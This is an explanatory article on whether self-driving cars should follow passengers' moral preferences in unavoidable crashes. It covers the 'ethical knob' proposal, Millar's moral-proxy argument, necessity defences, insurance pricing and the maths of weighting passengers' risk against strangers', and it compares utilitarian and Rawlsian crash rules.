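# Representing passengers' moral preferences in self-driving cars

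## What a self-driving car decides for its passengers

A self-driving car drives itself and does not rely on a human to take over. Everyone inside it is a passenger, even the owner. Anyone outside it whom its manoeuvres may harm, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or the occupant of another vehicle, is a third party. The same careful driving usually protects both groups, but when it does not, the car's software has to divide the risk between them.

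Philosophers, lawyers, economists and psychologists disagree about what rule a self-driving car should use to weigh harm to different people. One proposal is for the rule to reflect the passengers' own moral preferences. A moral preference here is a view about how much harm to one person should count against harm to another, and it need not be selfish. One passenger may put her own life first, while another may think that all lives count equally, or that people who bring a car onto the road should bear the danger it creates. The dispute is over whether the car should act on such views, how engineers could write them into its software, and what other people may do about a passenger whose view puts them at risk.

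Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, already carry the public in American and Chinese cities. Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo operates in 15 US markets, Motional and Uber run driverless services in Las Vegas, and Pony.ai runs them in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Companies run these fleets, and private ownership has barely begun. Tesla invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab for personal use in November 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use*). But it does not expect customers' cars to drive unsupervised before the second quarter of 2027, and then only as part of its own robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only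 inside Robotaxi zones*).

### How the software picks a path

In outline, a driving system works in four steps. First, software turns the signals from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Second, it predicts where each object may be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability for each, since a pedestrian at the kerb may wait or step out. Third, it scores a set of paths the car could take, adding penalties for the chance of a collision, passing too close to someone, breaking a traffic rule, harsh braking and delay. Finally, it steers the car along the path with the lowest total penalty, and the cycle repeats within a fraction of a second.

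Engineers can check the software's perception and prediction against what happened, for example whether a shape by the kerb was a child. Scoring possible paths also requires weights that no measurement supplies. Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the opposite lane. The car could hold its line and pass close to the cyclist. It could move toward the centre of the road, which gives the cyclist room but brings the passengers nearer to the lorry. It could also wait behind the cyclist, which would delay the passengers by perhaps half a minute. To rank these paths, the software needs relative weights for the cyclist's safety, the passengers' safety and the passengers' time.

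A passenger's moral preferences could enter through the car's ethics setting, the part of its programming that determines how it weighs harm to different people. In some designs, this setting would be an explicit number or rule. In others, a neural network learns to drive from recorded or simulated trips, and the weighting results from the examples and scores that engineers used in training, not from any single line of code. This makes the setting harder to inspect and harder to put under a passenger's control, but the car still trades one person's risk against another's.

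### Three standard cases

Much of the literature works with starker situations than the cyclist and the lorry. In an unavoidable-harm case, every manoeuvre open to the car puts someone at serious risk. The psychologists and computer scientist Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, drew three such cases:

- Several pedestrians or one passer-by: if the car keeps straight on, several pedestrians die; if it swerves, it kills one person at the side of the road.
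- One pedestrian or the passenger: going straight costs a pedestrian's life, and swerving costs the passenger's.
- Several pedestrians or the passenger: going straight kills a group of people on foot, while swerving kills only the person in the car.

The framing comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) traces to the philosophers Philippa Foot (1967) and Judith Jarvis Thomson (1976). A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track. Someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Philosophers use the story to ask whether it is right to kill one person to save five, and whether killing someone is worse than letting someone die.

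The choice between hitting several pedestrians and hitting one passer-by is almost the same as the trolley problem. Nobody in the car is in danger, so the passenger has no more at stake than any bystander. The problem changes when the passenger's life is at risk, because the person who turns the trolley risks nothing. If the choice is between one pedestrian and one passenger, counting lives produces a tie, and only a view about whether a car should give its passengers special protection or outsiders special care can break it. If the choice is between several pedestrians and the passenger, special protection for the passenger conflicts with saving the greater number, and a passenger who believes in saving the greater number must accept a car that would kill him to do it.

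All three cases are heavily simplified. Each outcome is certain, and the people have no specified ages and have done nothing wrong. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the cases leave out uncertainty, and they ask whether a car may avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, given that the car's passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the rider is to survive the collision. Swerving would shift the danger from the rider to the passenger and reduce it, which is closer to what a scoring step does in ordinary traffic. Researchers disagree about how often anything like the three cases happens on real roads. The cases can still be used to test the weights, because they leave out every consideration except who bears the harm.

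### Choosing in advance

Human drivers can face the same situations, but nobody asks them to decide beforehand what they would do. A driver who sees people in the road has a second or two to react, and the response is closer to reflex than to judgement. With a self-driving car, someone decided the response earlier, with time to think and consult colleagues. That person can foresee that a given rule will lead to a given death in some crash.

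A programmer may not have the same legal excuses as a human driver. Contissa and colleagues, who are legal scholars, consider a driver who did nothing to create the danger and who stays on course, killing several pedestrians, rather than swerve into one passer-by. They argue that the law may well excuse this driver, because it condemns deliberately causing a death more than failing to prevent one. A programmer who writes "stay on course" into the software can hardly use that defence, because going straight and swerving are both instructions, and choosing either is an act. A driver who saves his own life at a pedestrian's expense may also plead necessity, the defence that he was in serious danger and had no other way out. The programmer was never in danger, and lawyers disagree over whether necessity covers a person who chooses between other people's lives.

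A rule in a self-driving car's software also applies in every car that runs it, whereas a driver's swerve is a single event. After Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes and construction zones in California, the company issued a software recall that covered more than 4,400 vehicles, Walford reports. Engineers could change the weight given to a pedestrian's life across a fleet in the same way. An ethics setting is therefore more like a speed limit or a building code than like anything a single driver does, and it seems reasonable to ask for the kind of justification that a public rule needs.

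Bonnefon and colleagues argue that engineers can't decline to choose, because the program would need some rule for these dilemmas even if they never arose. Software with no explicit rule about lives still outputs a path. If its designers put a large penalty on leaving the lane and never considered who might be standing in it, the car will tend to stay in its lane and hit whoever is there. The designers would have made a choice without noticing, though how much blame they deserve for it is a separate question.

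### Whose preference

The manufacturer always writes a self-driving car's software, but the moral preferences built into it may be someone else's. Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups who could choose those preferences: the consumers who buy the cars, the manufacturers who program them, and the government, which can restrict what manufacturers offer.

If the passenger or owner decides, the car has a personal setting, which Contissa and colleagues imagine as a physical control called the ethical knob. If the maker decides, it is unlikely to follow its own private moral opinion, because it has to please customers and protect its reputation. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push makers toward cars that favour the passenger, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent and pedestrians have no part in that choice. Bonnefon and colleagues write that manufacturers and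 regulators must be consistent, avoid public outrage and not discourage buyers, all at the same time, and they warn that these three aims may be incompatible.

Society can set a car's moral preferences in more than one way. The state can require every car to use the same ethics setting, called a mandatory setting, on whatever grounds the legislature finds convincing. Alternatively, researchers can measure what the public wants and engineers can program cars accordingly. The two methods may produce different settings. Public opinion is also divided, since people in surveys tend to praise cars that would sacrifice the passenger but prefer a different kind for themselves.

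Bonnefon and colleagues had buyers in mind, but in 2026 most passengers of driverless cars are not buyers. An owner chooses a model, insures it, keeps it for years and could use the same ethics setting throughout, whereas a robotaxi rider spends a few minutes in a car whose software the operator chose. In Las Vegas, riders may decline the driverless car and switch to one with a human driver. Walford describes cabin controls there for the climate, the radio and a display of the surrounding traffic, but no ethics setting. An operator could add one to its app, but riders would then be adjusting a car they do not own, and the next rider might choose the opposite setting. Arguments based on ownership, or on a considered decision at the time of purchase, are therefore somewhat weaker for robotaxis, while arguments based on the risk to the passenger's life are just as strong.

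### Care and the fear of a fine

People choose a car's settings for intrinsic or extrinsic reasons. A driver who slows down near a school because she does not want to hurt a child has an intrinsic motivation. She values the act, or what it brings about, for itself. Her motivation is extrinsic if she slows because there is a speed camera at the gate, since it then comes from a reward or penalty that other people have attached to the act. The fine is a sanction, a penalty imposed from outside for a choice. A higher insurance premium or a loss of reputation can also be a sanction.

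A bystander cannot tell whether a driver is acting out of care or to avoid a fine. The difference shows when the camera breaks or the driver turns into a street without one. Many drivers have both motives, but a fine can weaken the care they already had, an effect economists call crowding out.

A passenger with a personal setting is in the same position as the driver. He may tell the car to count pedestrians' lives equally with his own because he believes they are equal, or because a selfish setting would raise his premium, as Contissa and colleagues expect. If the premium is his only reason, he could change the setting once another insurer charged less for a selfish one. It is less clear how the distinction applies to the car itself, which has a scoring rule instead of the driver's concern for children and dislike of fines. Engineers can build a weight on pedestrians' lives into that rule,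 or add a penalty that stands for a fine or a higher premium. Whether the weight and the penalty are the machine's counterparts of care and fear, or only resemble them, depends on how the system learns and what happens when the penalty is removed.

### Four positions

There are four common positions on the ethics setting. The first is that the passenger should choose it, so that each car follows the moral preferences of the person whose life it may risk. The second is that the state should require the same setting in every car, so that nobody can buy extra safety at the expense of people outside. The third is that someone should find out what the public prefers when a car must choose between lives, and cars should follow that preference. The fourth is that a car should have no setting for choosing between lives, and that its makers should concentrate on keeping it out of crashes without ranking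 the people it might hit.

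## The case for letting passengers choose

Supporters of a personal setting argue that if a car may one day have to kill its passenger, the passenger has a better claim to decide when it should do so than the company that wrote the software. They support this with a moral argument from medicine and a legal argument that courts can more easily forgive a passenger who saves herself than a programmer who makes the choice for her.

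### Settings as moral proxies

In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), the philosopher Jason Millar borrows the idea of a moral proxy from healthcare. A moral proxy is someone, usually a relative, who makes healthcare decisions for a patient who can't make them. The proxy is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. An ideal proxy would therefore only pass on the patient's wishes, though relatives find it hard to set aside their own.

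Millar argues that a machine can fill the same role. His example is an implanted defibrillator, a device that monitors the heartbeat and shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. He imagines a patient called Jane, who agrees to the implant after a heart attack. Three years later it saves her life with shocks that feel like kicks from a horse. If Jane later decides she does not want to be resuscitated again, the device will still try to resuscitate her unless someone switches it off. Whether the device is on or off therefore determines whether it will try to resuscitate Jane, a choice that would be hers in a hospital.

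Millar argues against technological neutrality, the view that a defibrillator is only a tool and that moral judgements apply to its designers and users. His argument only requires engineers to treat the device as if it were a proxy and ask whose wishes it carries out, which they can do without claiming that it has a mind. If Jane cannot change the setting, the device carries out the wishes of whoever can. Doctors used to routinely make such decisions for their patients, and sometimes lied to them. Medicine has since replaced this paternalism with informed consent, which requires that patients can understand the decision, are free from pressure, know the reasonable options and can change their minds later.

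Millar's example involving a car is the tunnel problem, which he had presented to general readers a year earlier in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out, trips and falls in the lane. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. Millar thinks the problem has no objectively correct answer, so any answer an engineer picks for every car is arbitrary. He sees the choice as an end-of-life decision for the passenger, comparable to refusing chemotherapy or resuscitation, and thinks that knowing how to build the car gives an engineer no authority to make it.

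Suppose Google's engineers program the car always to protect its passenger when the car is not legally at fault. A passenger who feels obliged to risk his life for a child would then be riding in a car that would kill the child to protect him. Millar calls this paternalistic, and thinks it would be so even if the engineers had happened to pick what the passenger wanted, because they left him out of the decision. Market research into what most customers would choose is therefore not enough. The passenger also has to choose before the emergency because, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* points out, there may be no time to use an override button.

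In the Robohub article, Millar recommends that engineers seek passengers' consent in proportion to what is at stake, as hospital staff do with patients. Asking passengers about every possible crash would hold back a technology that could reduce the total number of deaths.

However, a patient who refuses resuscitation gives up only her own life, whereas in the tunnel the child's life is also at stake, and the child has not been consulted. If people should decide the questions that affect them most deeply, both the passenger and the child have a claim. The comparison with medicine therefore strongly supports a passenger who wants the car to sacrifice him, but gives much weaker support to one who wants it to hit the child. Two of Millar's examples are passengers who would give up their lives: a very old woman who would always die to save a child, and an animal lover who would hit the wall to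 spare a deer. He adds that most people might choose not to swerve and that this would also be reasonable, but medical ethics has no equivalent of a patient whose treatment decision kills a bystander.

A defender of passenger choice could reply that someone has to choose, and that the manufacturer has not consulted the child either. This is a good argument against letting manufacturers choose, but a weaker one against letting a legislature choose, because a legislature represents pedestrians as well as passengers.

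### The three modes of the knob

The ethical knob of Contissa and colleagues is a design for the kind of choice that Millar wants passengers to have. It has three modes. In altruistic mode, other people's lives outweigh the passengers' lives, and the car always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside. In impartial mode, all lives count equally and the car takes the path with the fewest deaths. In egoistic mode, the passengers' lives outweigh the others, and the car always protects the people inside. The modes produce these results in the three standard cases:

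| Case | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Swerves; the passer-by dies | Swerves; the passer-by dies | Swerves; the passer-by dies |
| One pedestrian or the passenger | Swerves; the passenger dies | A tie, which a default rule or a random draw breaks | Goes straight; the pedestrian dies |
| Several pedestrians or the passenger | Swerves; the passenger dies | Swerves; the passenger dies | Goes straight; the pedestrians die |

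The altruistic and impartial modes look similar here because the car has only one person in it. With four passengers and one pedestrian, the impartial car would save the passengers, while the altruistic car would kill them if its rule applied without exception.

When no passenger is in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. Many people believe that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and a passenger with that belief might want a car that stays on course rather than swerving into the passer-by. She cannot choose this with the knob, which only lets her decide how much her own life counts against the lives of others, one of the moral preferences she may have. The restriction fits Millar's reasoning, since the passenger's special authority comes from the danger to her own life.

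A customer could get much the same result by buying a car with one fixed mode, but Contissa and colleagues prefer a knob because circumstances change. A passenger who normally travels in altruistic mode might turn the knob toward egoism when her child is in the car, and others might consider their age or life expectancy. Contissa and colleagues also suggest that the egoistic mode could protect the passenger's family outside the car. The three modes are a simplification that works when each outcome is certain, and the proposal also includes a continuous knob for risks that are only probable.

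### The driver, the programmer and the passenger

In their legal argument, Contissa and colleagues compare three people who could decide the outcome of a crash: a human driver who did nothing to create the danger, a programmer who sets the car's response in advance, and a passenger who turns the knob.

The law may excuse a driver who stays on course and hits several pedestrians rather than swerving into one passer-by, but it would hardly excuse a programmer who instructed the car in advance to do the same. A passenger who sets the knob is in the programmer's position, because she chooses before any car is heading toward anyone. The distinction between acting and omitting to act depends on events already being under way, so it doesn't apply to her choice. Every mode therefore swerves in the table's first row, since nobody could justify deciding in advance to kill several people when the car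 could kill one.

When the passenger's own life is at stake, the relevant defence is necessity. Its details vary between countries, but Contissa and colleagues name two common requirements. The accused must have faced a present danger of serious bodily harm that he did not voluntarily cause and could not otherwise avoid, and his response must have been proportionate to that danger. They think a human driver who stays on course to save himself can rely on necessity, even if several pedestrians die.

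The programmer faces no danger, and their liability depends on the country. Where courts extend the necessity defense to someone who harms one person to rescue another, they could not punish the programmer for choosing to save either one pedestrian or one passenger. Elsewhere, both choices are legally doubtful because the programmer has arbitrarily picked one of two lives. If saving one passenger would kill several pedestrians, Contissa and colleagues doubt that any country's law could justify programming the car to do so.

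The knob gives the decision back to someone who would be in danger in a crash. A passenger who chooses an egoistic setting foresees that such a crash could happen, and if it does, the setting saves that passenger's life. Contissa and colleagues conclude that necessity may protect the passenger from criminal punishment as it would protect a driver, although the passenger might still have to pay compensation. A manufacturer whose knob offers only lawful options should have no obligations beyond those it has for an ordinary car, which would make self-driving cars easier to bring to market.

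On this account, two identical cars could kill the same pedestrians in the same way, and a court might excuse the person who chose one car's behavior but convict the person who chose the other's. Courts already often excuse a terrified person for something they would punish in a calm outsider. But a passenger who sets a knob at home is also calm, so the comparison may not justify excusing them.

### Necessity without an emergency

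Whether necessity can cover a choice a passenger made months earlier depends partly on whether it is a justification or an excuse. A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves the act unlawful but frees the person from blame. German law has both kinds. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the interest it harms. Section 35 excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to his own life or the life of a relative or another person close to him.

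An egoistic setting does not fit comfortably under either justification or excuse. It fails the test for justification because one passenger's life does not substantially outweigh one pedestrian's, let alone several. Excuse is more promising, since it can cover a person who kills to survive. But one of the usual reasons for excusing such a person is that fear overwhelms judgement, and the passenger had all the time he wanted to choose the setting. The requirement of a present danger is also hard to meet, because he chose the setting before there was any danger and did nothing once it arose.

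One reply is that the setting could count as a standing instruction that takes effect only in the crash, when the danger is real. German lawyers also commonly give a second reason for the excuse, that the act saved a life and so did less wrong than an ordinary killing, and this remains true if the act was planned ahead. Courts have also not always refused necessity to people who had time to think. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, although the operation was certain to kill the weaker one, and one of the judges relied expressly on necessity. Unlike in the passenger's case, however, the judges knew exactly who would die, had medical evidence that both twins would die without the operation, and gave permission beforehand.

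English law also gives reason to doubt that a defence of necessity would protect a human driver. In 1884 a court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a companion to stay alive. In a country where necessity would not protect the driver, the passenger can't claim the same protection.

The necessity defence is therefore least secure in egoistic mode, where the passenger needs it most and courts would probably object most strongly. A passenger in altruistic mode does not need it, because he is the one who dies, and in impartial mode he needs it only if the car breaks a tie in his favour. Contissa and colleagues write that necessity may apply, but they doubt that it would if the danger to the passenger was remote and the pedestrian's death was certain.

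The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio hoped to use the law of necessity to work out how to program self-driving cars even while people disagree about moral principles. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his answer does not achieve this. The same doubt applies to the knob, since judges would have to decide how selfish a passenger may be, and existing cases do not settle that question.

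### Riders who never chose

The legal argument also assumes that the person in danger set the knob, which may not be true in a robotaxi. If the rider never touches the setting, the car uses the operator's default. Like the programmer of a pre-programmed car, the operator made the choice beforehand and faced no danger, so the necessity defense would protect the operator no better than it protects that car's maker.

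The operator could ask riders to choose when they book, but whether this would help depends on how it asked. Millar is wary of default settings because people may accept them without knowing that they are accepting a moral decision. He would rather have users switch such modes on explicitly. A rider who taps "agree" in a hurry has formally made a choice but may not have given informed consent. A court might also hesitate to treat the tap as a decision to put her own life ahead of someone else's.

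Shared cars raise a further problem, because there is one knob and there may be four passengers. If the person who booked the ride has chosen altruistic mode, the car may kill three others who never agreed to it. Millar objects to engineers making that same choice for passengers. A car could refuse to leave impartial mode unless everyone on board consents, but then a passenger's own preference would count only when she travelled alone or with people who agreed with her. Children can't consent, so a parent would have to decide for them, and would be choosing between the child in the car and someone in the road, perhaps another child.

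### Lin's objection, and the price of selfishness

The philosopher Patrick Lin objected to adjustable ethics settings in a 2014 *Wired* article whose title called them a terrible idea. One of his objections is that the manufacturer still shares the blame for what the settings allow, because it decides which options exist. The other is that customers will make bad choices. Some customers will be extremely selfish, and others might want the car to spare or target particular kinds of people.

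Contissa and colleagues accept much of the point about responsibility. They agree with Lin that if a knob allows an illegal choice, the manufacturer is liable along with the passenger. They argue that legislators or courts should decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and the manufacturer can then build a knob that does not turn past that limit. This protects the manufacturer once the limit is clear. Until then, it would have to guess, and a wrong guess would affect every car it had sold.

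Limiting the choice also gives the state part of the decision that Millar wanted to leave to the passenger. If the law forbids settings that put the passenger ahead of others, passengers can choose only between equality and self-sacrifice. If it allows a moderate preference for oneself, the state decides how much extra risk pedestrians must accept, and passengers choose within that range. Supporters of a mandatory setting would remove the choice altogether, because they expect it to leave everyone less safe.

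The knob protects third parties against some of the worst choices because it treats them all alike. A passenger who dislikes cyclists cannot set it to give them less weight than other people. If a system accepted any moral preference, some customers would ask for discriminatory settings, which manufacturers in many countries could not legally provide. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, give the example of a car that systematically hits women or people of colour.

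Within the legal limit, passengers could pay for the risk they create. Omoju Miller, then a machine learning engineer at the software company GitHub, proposed a version of this at a conference covered by Fortune (2019). People would pick a "morality mode", which could be an aggressive one for someone who enjoys speeding and cutting off other motorists. The owner would be liable if the car hit another vehicle. Miller's proposal covers everyday driving style as well as emergencies, but it relies on liability after a collision, which doesn't help anyone killed in it.

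Insurance would put a price on the setting earlier. Contissa and colleagues imagine a passenger who values his own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. His car is about to hit a stranger, who will certainly die unless it swerves, but swerving carries a 2% risk of killing him. The car multiplies that risk by 99 and gets 1.98, which outweighs the 1 assigned to the stranger's certain death, so it stays on course and kills the stranger. Swerving would have given a 98% chance that nobody died. A selfish setting can therefore increase the number of deaths as well as change who dies. Contissa and colleagues conclude that insurers should charge more for it or cover less. They describe the problem as moral hazard, the tendency to take greater risks when someone else bears part of the cost.

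They give no figures, and the surcharge might be small. Suppose that an egoistic setting causes one extra third-party death per million cars each year, and that each death costs the insurer $5 million. The extra cost would be $5 per car per year. Hardly anyone who wanted their car to protect them first would change their mind to save $5. A premium based on expected compensation makes passengers pay for the harm, on average, but may do little to prevent that harm.

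An altruistic passenger should pay less for liability insurance, which compensates people outside the car, but more for life insurance, which pays out when the passenger dies. The total cost of insurance might therefore favour altruism only slightly, or not at all.

### What kind of autonomy is at stake

Millar's argument is about autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life. Santoni de Sio and Fossa build on a 2020 expert report for the European Commission and find that driving automation affects autonomy by changing people's control over driving decisions, their freedom to travel in pursuit of a good life, and their power to influence transport policy.

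Control over driving decisions is closest to Millar's concern, and it covers more than crashes. How much room a car gives a cyclist, or how readily it stops for someone at a crossing, also expresses a driver's values. If the manufacturer fixes these habits, the passenger loses a way to act on her own values in traffic. But Santoni de Sio and Fossa are not sure that a menu of preferences would restore it, because choosing a setting is indirect control. They think this kind of autonomy is more likely a reason to prefer cars that share the driving with a person.

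Shared driving would make self-driving cars much less useful to people who can't drive because of a disability or old age. A fully self-driving car could let them reach work, friends or a doctor without help, and could let other passengers do something else while they travel. For people who can't drive, the freedom to travel may matter far more than a say in how the car handles a rare emergency. A personal setting has the advantage of being compatible with full automation, as long as it is simple enough for everyone who depends on the car.

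The importance of being able to influence policy is a reason to decide crash settings publicly rather than give each passenger a knob. These settings distribute risk among everyone who shares the road, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa warn that the combined choices of individual passengers could systematically disadvantage elderly people, cyclists or ethnic minorities. People outside the car have no access to its settings, so they can influence what it does only through a parliament or another public body with authority to represent everyone on the road.

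## How a passenger's setting becomes a manoeuvre

A real car would have only probabilities, since a swerve into a barrier might kill the passenger or only bruise her. For such cases, the continuous knob of Contissa and colleagues gives the passenger a weight, *x*, from 0 to 1, and third parties the remainder, 1 − *x*. The car is impartial at 0.5. At 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as a stranger's (0.6 against 0.4).

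### One passenger and one pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path. If the car swerves, it will kill the passenger with probability *p* and endanger nobody else. If it goes straight, it will kill the pedestrian with probability *q* and leave the passenger unhurt. The car multiplies each probability by the weight of the life at risk, which gives the expected disutility of each manoeuvre, and takes the manoeuvre with the lower figure. It swerves when

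*x*·*p* < (1 − *x*)·*q*

The right-hand side is *q* − *x*·*q*. Moving the terms with *x* to the left gives *x*·(*p* + *q*) < *q*, so the car swerves when

*x* < *q* / (*p* + *q*)

Everything on the right comes from the situation on the road, and the passenger supplies only *x*. Each emergency therefore has its own threshold, and the car protects the passenger if the setting is above it.

In Contissa and colleagues' example, the passenger's setting, *x*, is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. The threshold is 0.9 / 1.4, or about 0.64, slightly above the passenger's setting. If the pedestrian's risk of death falls to 70%, going straight scores 0.28 and the threshold drops to 0.58, so the car goes straight. An impartial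 car would still swerve, because 50% is a smaller risk than 70%.

So a mildly selfish setting changes what the car does only when the two risks are fairly close. At a setting of 0.6, the car acts differently from an impartial car only if the pedestrian's risk is between 1 and 1.5 times the passenger's.

The result also depends on how well the car can estimate the risks. With *x* at 0.6 and the passenger's risk at 50%, the car switches from one manoeuvre to the other when the pedestrian's risk passes 75%. A small error around that point would reverse the decision. In *Ethics for Robots*, the philosopher Derek Leben (2019) suggests estimating each person's risk from the relative speed and angle of the collision, the person's size and age, and whether they are on foot, on a bicycle or inside a vehicle. Records of past fatal crashes could supply the probabilities, and average values could fill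 in whatever the sensors miss, though these averages are unlikely to be exact for any particular crash. Turning the knob from 0.58 to 0.6 moves the switching point from 69% to 75%, which is probably too small a difference for a car to distinguish in the last second before an impact.

### How selfish a setting the law could allow

The passenger in the insurance example, who values his life 99 times as much as a stranger's, has set *x* to 0.99. His car lets a stranger die rather than expose him to a 2% risk, because his setting is above the threshold for that risk, which is 1 / 1.02, or about 0.98. A legislature could forbid this outcome by capping *x* just below that threshold.

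A cap of 0.98 would still be very permissive. Contissa and colleagues also consider a passenger who chooses 0.95 and faces a 10% risk from swerving while the pedestrian faces certain death. The car goes straight, since 0.095 is more than 0.05, and they doubt that this would be lawful. Ruling it out takes a cap below 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91. A cap is easier to judge as the risk a passenger must accept to save someone else from certain death:

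| Passenger weight (*x*) | Value of the passenger's life relative to a stranger's | Risk to the passenger above which the car lets the stranger die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | None; at 100% there is a tie |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.0% |

The same figures show how much harm a cap permits. With *x* at 0.6, the worst departure from impartiality comes when going straight is sure to kill the stranger and swerving would carry a risk of just over 67% of killing the passenger. Going straight then raises the expected number of deaths from about 0.67 to 1. With *x* at 0.99, going straight in the worst case raises it from about 0.01 to 1.

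A cap on *x* limits only the ratio between the two risks. A car set to 0.6 goes straight when the passenger's risk is 50% and the pedestrian's is 70%, but also when the risks are 0.05% and 0.07%. The necessity defence requires serious danger, and a passenger facing a 0.05% risk would have trouble claiming it. Lawmakers could add a minimum, so that the car is impartial unless the passenger's own risk is above, say, 5%. The car in the 2% case would then swerve whatever the setting.

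The ends of the scale need a separate fix. If *x* is exactly 1, third parties have no weight. When the passenger would be safe either way, swerving and going straight both score zero, so the formula doesn't favour missing the pedestrian. Similarly, if the passenger's weight is 0, the formula doesn't favour sparing the passenger even when doing so would harm nobody else. Engineers would have to stop the knob short of both ends, or add a rule that breaks such ties in favour of fewer deaths.

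### Several people at risk

To extend the rule to groups, Contissa and colleagues multiply each side's score by the number of people at risk on that side. Suppose the car in the first example, which scored 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, holds four passengers and there are two people in the road. Swerving now scores 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 and going straight scores 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, so the car goes straight. Even an impartial car would do the same, because swerving would cause two deaths on average and going straight would cause 1.8.

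The continuous knob lets passengers express views that the three modes don't allow. If either one passenger or *n* pedestrians will certainly die, the car protects the passenger only when *x* is above *n* / (*n* + 1), which is 0.5 for one pedestrian, 0.67 for two and 0.83 for five. If the passenger chooses 0.6, the car would save them over one pedestrian but sacrifice them to save two. In the egoistic mode, the car saves its passenger however many people are in the road, which corresponds to an *x* extremely close to 1.

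These examples assume that each manoeuvre endangers only people inside the car or only people outside it, and that death is the only harm. In practice, hard braking might injure the passenger, and a swerve might endanger a cyclist as well as the passenger. Engineers could handle this by multiplying passengers' risks by *x* and third parties' by 1 − *x*, adding them up for each manoeuvre, and counting an injury as some fraction of a death. Choosing that fraction would be another moral judgement, and the passenger can't use the knob to make it.

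### Adding up harm or protecting the worst-off person

The utilitarian approach adds up risks and aims for the least total harm. Leben rejects it in favour of a rule based on John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls asked what principles people would agree to from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. He argued that they would play safe and choose the arrangement whose worst-off member does best, a rule called maximin. Leben applies maximin to crashes by identifying the person each manoeuvre endangers most, then choosing the manoeuvre whose most endangered person has the best chance of survival.

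Contissa and colleagues compare the two approaches in a case where the passenger is safe, so the knob has no effect. Going straight has a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, while swerving has a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by.

| Manoeuvre | Total expected deaths | Highest risk to any one person |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Swerve | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.6 |

A utilitarian car goes straight because that gives the lower number of expected deaths, 0.9. A Rawlsian car swerves because nobody then faces a risk above 60%, although the expected number of deaths doubles.

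John Danaher's summary of Leben's proposal, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), describes a car that must either hit four pedestrians, leaving each a 5% chance of survival, or hit a wall, leaving its passenger a 1% chance. The Rawlsian car hits the pedestrians, because 5% is a better worst outcome than 1%. On average, this kills 3.8 people, while hitting the wall would kill about one. If the two survival chances were reversed, the car would hit the wall.

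Contissa and colleagues object that people behind the veil of ignorance would not choose the Rawlsian rule. In their example, there are four people outside the car. Someone equally likely to be any of them has a 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 1.8 / 4 = 0.45 chance (misprinted in the paper as 0.5) if it swerves, so a self-interested person would prefer that it go straight. They add that someone who dies after a 60% risk is no better off than someone who dies after a 90% risk, so the size of the risk is a poor measure of how badly off a person is. They find the rule more plausible, though still very debatable, when the harms are certain and differ in severity, for example when the car must either paralyse one person's legs or cause three people to lose one leg each.

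Leben replies that people behind the veil do not know how many people are in each position. They know that someone could face a 90% risk, but they cannot calculate their own chances because they do not know to divide by four. He wants the veil to be this thick because its purpose is to give everyone identical interests, and people who knew that a bad position was rare would be tempted to gamble on avoiding it. He also objects that adding up risks lets benefits to many people outweigh one person's suffering. In this case one person faces a risk of 0.9 and each of the others would face 0.6, so the total of 1.8 is not a risk that any one person faces.

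The dispute over equal chances is much older than self-driving cars. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), imagined a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job at home and a fascinating, well-paid one in Chicago. She would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, she should take the dull job, however small the danger. Many decision theorists hold that someone with no evidence about which outcome is likelier should treat them all as equally likely. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, notes that much of the debate about Rawls concerns whether Rawls can deny people such probabilities. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

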